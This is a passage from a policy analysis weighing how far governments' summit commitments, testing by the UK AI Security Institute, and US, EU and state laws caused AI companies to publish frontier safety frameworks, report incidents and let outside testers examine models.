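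|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Observations showing that it is unsafe to continue | Risk thresholds set in advance | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
| Safeguards | Protections needed to contain the risk | Specific measures at each threshold | Measures to keep risks below the thresholds |
| Testing | Procedures to catch early warning signs | Risk assessment before development and release | Risk assessment across a model's life |
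| Halting | Readiness to pause | Preparations to pause | A promise not to develop or deploy |
| Accountability | Checks by insiders and outsiders | Internal governance and outside verification | Internal roles, and an explanation of outsiders' part |

The order of publication doesn't prove that officials copied METR, because risk managers in other industries also use thresholds and safeguards. But the British government said it had gathered its practices from research institutes and companies, and that some companies were already using them. On the day of the Seoul announcement, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) summed up the commitments as a promise to make responsible scaling policies.

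In another passage of the Seoul text, the companies affirmed eight "current best practices", from attacking their own models in tests to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. These match the eight White House commitments that Wang and colleagues describe, one by one and in the same order.

The labs and METR had also been listening to governments. In a footnote, METR cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, as an example of existing discussion of responsible scaling. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged both METR's work and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. It thanked METR in far more specific terms, and when it announced the policy, it credited METR with originating the framework that had inspired the policy. British ministers therefore seem to have encouraged an idea that other people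 designed.

Governments added a deadline, brought in companies from China, Korea and the Gulf, and asked for thresholds to take account of home governments' views. They also left an exception suggested by METR out of the Seoul promise to halt. Under that exception, a developer could keep going if others were scaling dangerously and it had exhausted every other way of preventing this, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

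The governments asked for a firmer promise than METR had designed on only one point, when they left out the exception to the pledge to pause. They may have done this simply to keep the text short. The labs mostly kept an exception anyway, or added one later. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

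### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These commitments came before every initiative in this account and covered six of the nine areas in the British guide of 2023.

The White House commitments are therefore a serious rival explanation for much of what companies described before Bletchley Park, and for the eight practices they affirmed at Seoul. Anthropic noted in its first policy that its safety measures for the models it was then releasing overlapped substantially with its White House commitments. But those commitments did not commit companies to setting thresholds or promising to halt. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft signed them in July 2023 and published no framework for another 19 months, so the commitments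 alone don't explain why all three published one just before the Paris deadline.

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies kept these American promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights, and looked for evidence in each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

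Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average just over 50%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the American safety institute. The low scores partly reflect secrecy, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish such details and may have good reason to keep security measures private.

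The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Signing two months earlier can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had over 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The same probably applies to the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done the main thing required before they signed.

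The study can't show what the White House caused either, because it covers only companies that signed. The researchers recommended that signatories later report what they had done, partly to show whether the promises had changed their behaviour.

### European and American laws

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The final code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025, and their developers' duties under the Act began that August. Companies that follow the code should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's law on published frameworks, SB 53, was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025.

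None of these final texts can have caused the first frameworks, because METR had already counted 12 by March 2025. The European drafts are harder to rule out, since the first came out in November 2024 and already called for a safety framework. A company writing one that winter could have had both the Paris summit and the European drafts in mind, but the drafts gave it no reason to publish in the second week of February.

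The laws explain later changes much better. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks, either new or updated, as European and American compliance dates approached. Some of the new content is easy to trace to a law. Meta now says it will give the authorities summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. California's law requires such summaries, and the Seoul text does not mention them.

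Incident reporting has a similar history. The Seoul text contains only a general promise to work towards sharing information. The laws and the European code set deadlines:

| Text | When a company must report a serious incident |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem |
| SB 53 (California) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
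| RAISE Act (New York) | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

Anthropic's compliance document sets out how the company detects and reports incidents under the Californian and European rules. Korea's Act also has a 24-hour deadline, but the government said in January that no model came under it, so it is unlikely to have shaped these procedures yet.

The laws also limit how long Seoul's effect could last. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI would probably have needed a framework by January 2026 under California's law, and perhaps earlier under Europe's, so the Paris deadline may have brought their publication forward by up to 11 months. Neither law seems likely to have required a framework from G42 or Cohere, which do not build the largest models. Seoul's effect may therefore have lasted longest at companies whose models pose less danger.

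Mistral's record is a reason not to give Europe too much credit. Mistral is the best-known developer based in the EU and signed at Seoul, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no framework that it had published.

### Customers and competitors

Business customers want AI products that are secure and won't get them sued. That could explain why Cohere's framework concentrates on ordinary business risks. It could also explain why all 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, since they would tell buyers that anyway. Customer demand is a poor explanation for promises to halt development, because few customers want their supplier to stop improving its product. The contracts are private, so there is little direct evidence either way.

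Competition is a stronger alternative explanation, at least for the first three frameworks. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published their own within eight months. Contact between companies may also have helped. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but the members are also the largest developers, which may explain the gap.

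Competition has since weakened labs' commitments, as labs made their pause pledges depend on what their rivals do. Competition also can't easily explain why so many frameworks appeared within days of each other in February 2025.

| Rival cause | When it began | What it could explain | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, labels, reports on models | Thresholds and promises to halt |
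| EU AI Act and code | Act in force August 2024; final code July 2025 | Revised frameworks and incident reporting; perhaps some early content | The rush before the Paris summit |
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Revised frameworks, incident reporting, reports on internal use | The first 12 frameworks |
| RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Faster incident reporting | Anything before late 2025 |
| Customers | Throughout | Security and protection against ordinary business risks | Promises to halt |
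| Competition | Throughout | The first three frameworks; weaker pause pledges in 2026 | The rush before the Paris summit |

### British testing and the removal test

AISI lost early access in September 2026 because Washington no longer consented to it, though Britain wanted the models as much as before. The episode shows that Anthropic gave more weight to an American request than to a British one, but not whether it would keep sending models to AISI if Britain stopped asking.

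As Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, AISI got its access back without any legal power to demand it. The companies were therefore still willing to cooperate once Washington had no objection. They may find the tests useful, want to stay on good terms with ministers, or both.

A proper test of AISI's influence would be for Britain to close it. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have their own staff, private testers and CAISI, but by its own account OpenAI would find some weaknesses much harder to catch.

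The timing supports the case for British influence here as well. According to Computer Weekly, the report that Anthropic and two other labs had not given early access came out in late April 2024, and by 21 June Anthropic had submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bad publicity may have led Anthropic to act sooner, or the company may just have had a new model ready by then.

Signing a summit text was not enough to produce British access to unreleased models. Meta and xAI took part in the Bletchley session and signed at Seoul, yet neither is publicly confirmed to have let Britain test a model before release. The credit for the access other companies gave belongs mainly to AISI, whose staff had something useful to offer them.

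### OpenAI's Canadian promises and the timing test

OpenAI's promises to Canada included looser criteria for alerting the police, but the company says it had made that change before ministers summoned it. By the timing test, the ministers can take credit only for what came afterwards, such as direct contacts for the Canadian police, which no other government is known to have requested.

Both halves of that conclusion have a weakness. OpenAI itself supplied the date of the earlier change, without documents, when it had a strong reason to show that it had not waited for a scandal. The later promises came soon after the shooting, when press coverage and the prospect of lawsuits were pushing OpenAI in the same direction as the ministers, so the timing doesn't show how much the ministers contributed.

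The wording of the company's promises gives a little evidence about what prompted them. The company promised better detection of banned users, which it could have done out of concern for its reputation or American courts alone. Those concerns would have given it less reason to offer the police in one country a direct contact, so that promise was probably a response to the ministers.

Governments also caused some smaller steps elsewhere. Anthropic would not have named a representative under Korea's AI Basic Act without the Act, and nobody would have answered the Hiroshima questionnaire if the G7 had not asked for one. These steps are easy to attribute because only one authority wanted each of them, but they changed little about how the labs build or release models.

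### The case that the initiatives mattered

Those who credit the governments can point to the summit's deadline. By October 2023, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still had no finished scaling policy, although they had signed the White House commitments and answered the British request for safety policies. All three published a framework after promising to do so by a particular date. xAI is an even better example, because it met the summit's deadline with a draft and then missed its own deadline for the final version. A date that governments and journalists were watching seems to have worked better than one the company chose for itself.

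The nine companies that published later also mattered, because they included Meta and xAI, which were building models at or near the frontier. Before Seoul, neither had said in a published framework what level of danger would make it act.

Britain built a new testing capacity in AISI, which had the staff and equipment to find weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their protections after government testers found weaknesses in them. This is the best evidence that any of the four governments changed the models themselves.

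Finally, the voluntary frameworks may have made later laws easier to pass. METR had hoped for this in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as a testbed for future rules. A legislator in 2025 could point out that a dozen companies already published such documents, which made it harder for the companies to call a duty to publish them impossible. But the credit for California's law can't all go to the Seoul summit. In the footnote that mentions Donelan, METR also cites a press release on responsible scaling that a California state senator issued eight months before the summit.

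### The case that they recorded existing plans

Critics can reply that the three leading labs, whose decisions matter most, already had frameworks. The governments took a design from METR and a list of practices from the White House, and asked companies to sign. The companies furthest from complying could ignore the promise with little consequence, and eight of the 20 did.

The documents that governments appear to have prompted are often thin. xAI's draft applied to none of its existing models, and Cohere's framework has no thresholds. Gallagher argues that companies are writing largely inadequate standards for themselves. In 2026 The Midas Project found that companies seemed to set aside their commitments whenever these conflicted with releasing a model. If that is right, a deadline for publishing the commitments would not have made much difference to safety.

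The leading labs' retreat from their pause pledges is the critics' best evidence, and it is a partial test of what companies do when government pressure is removed. Political support for regulation in the United States had faded, as Anthropic noted when it changed its policy. California now required companies to publish frameworks but not to promise a halt, and they kept publishing while weakening that promise.

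The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The supporters' case is about who published a framework, when, and how well AISI tested some models, and the publication dates and repaired safeguards support it. The critics' case is mostly about whether the leading labs made any decision they would otherwise have avoided. On that question the critics have the stronger case, since no lab is publicly known to have held back a model because of a promise to any of these governments.

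Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each commitment. A Seoul signatory could add when it began work on its framework and who had already asked for one.
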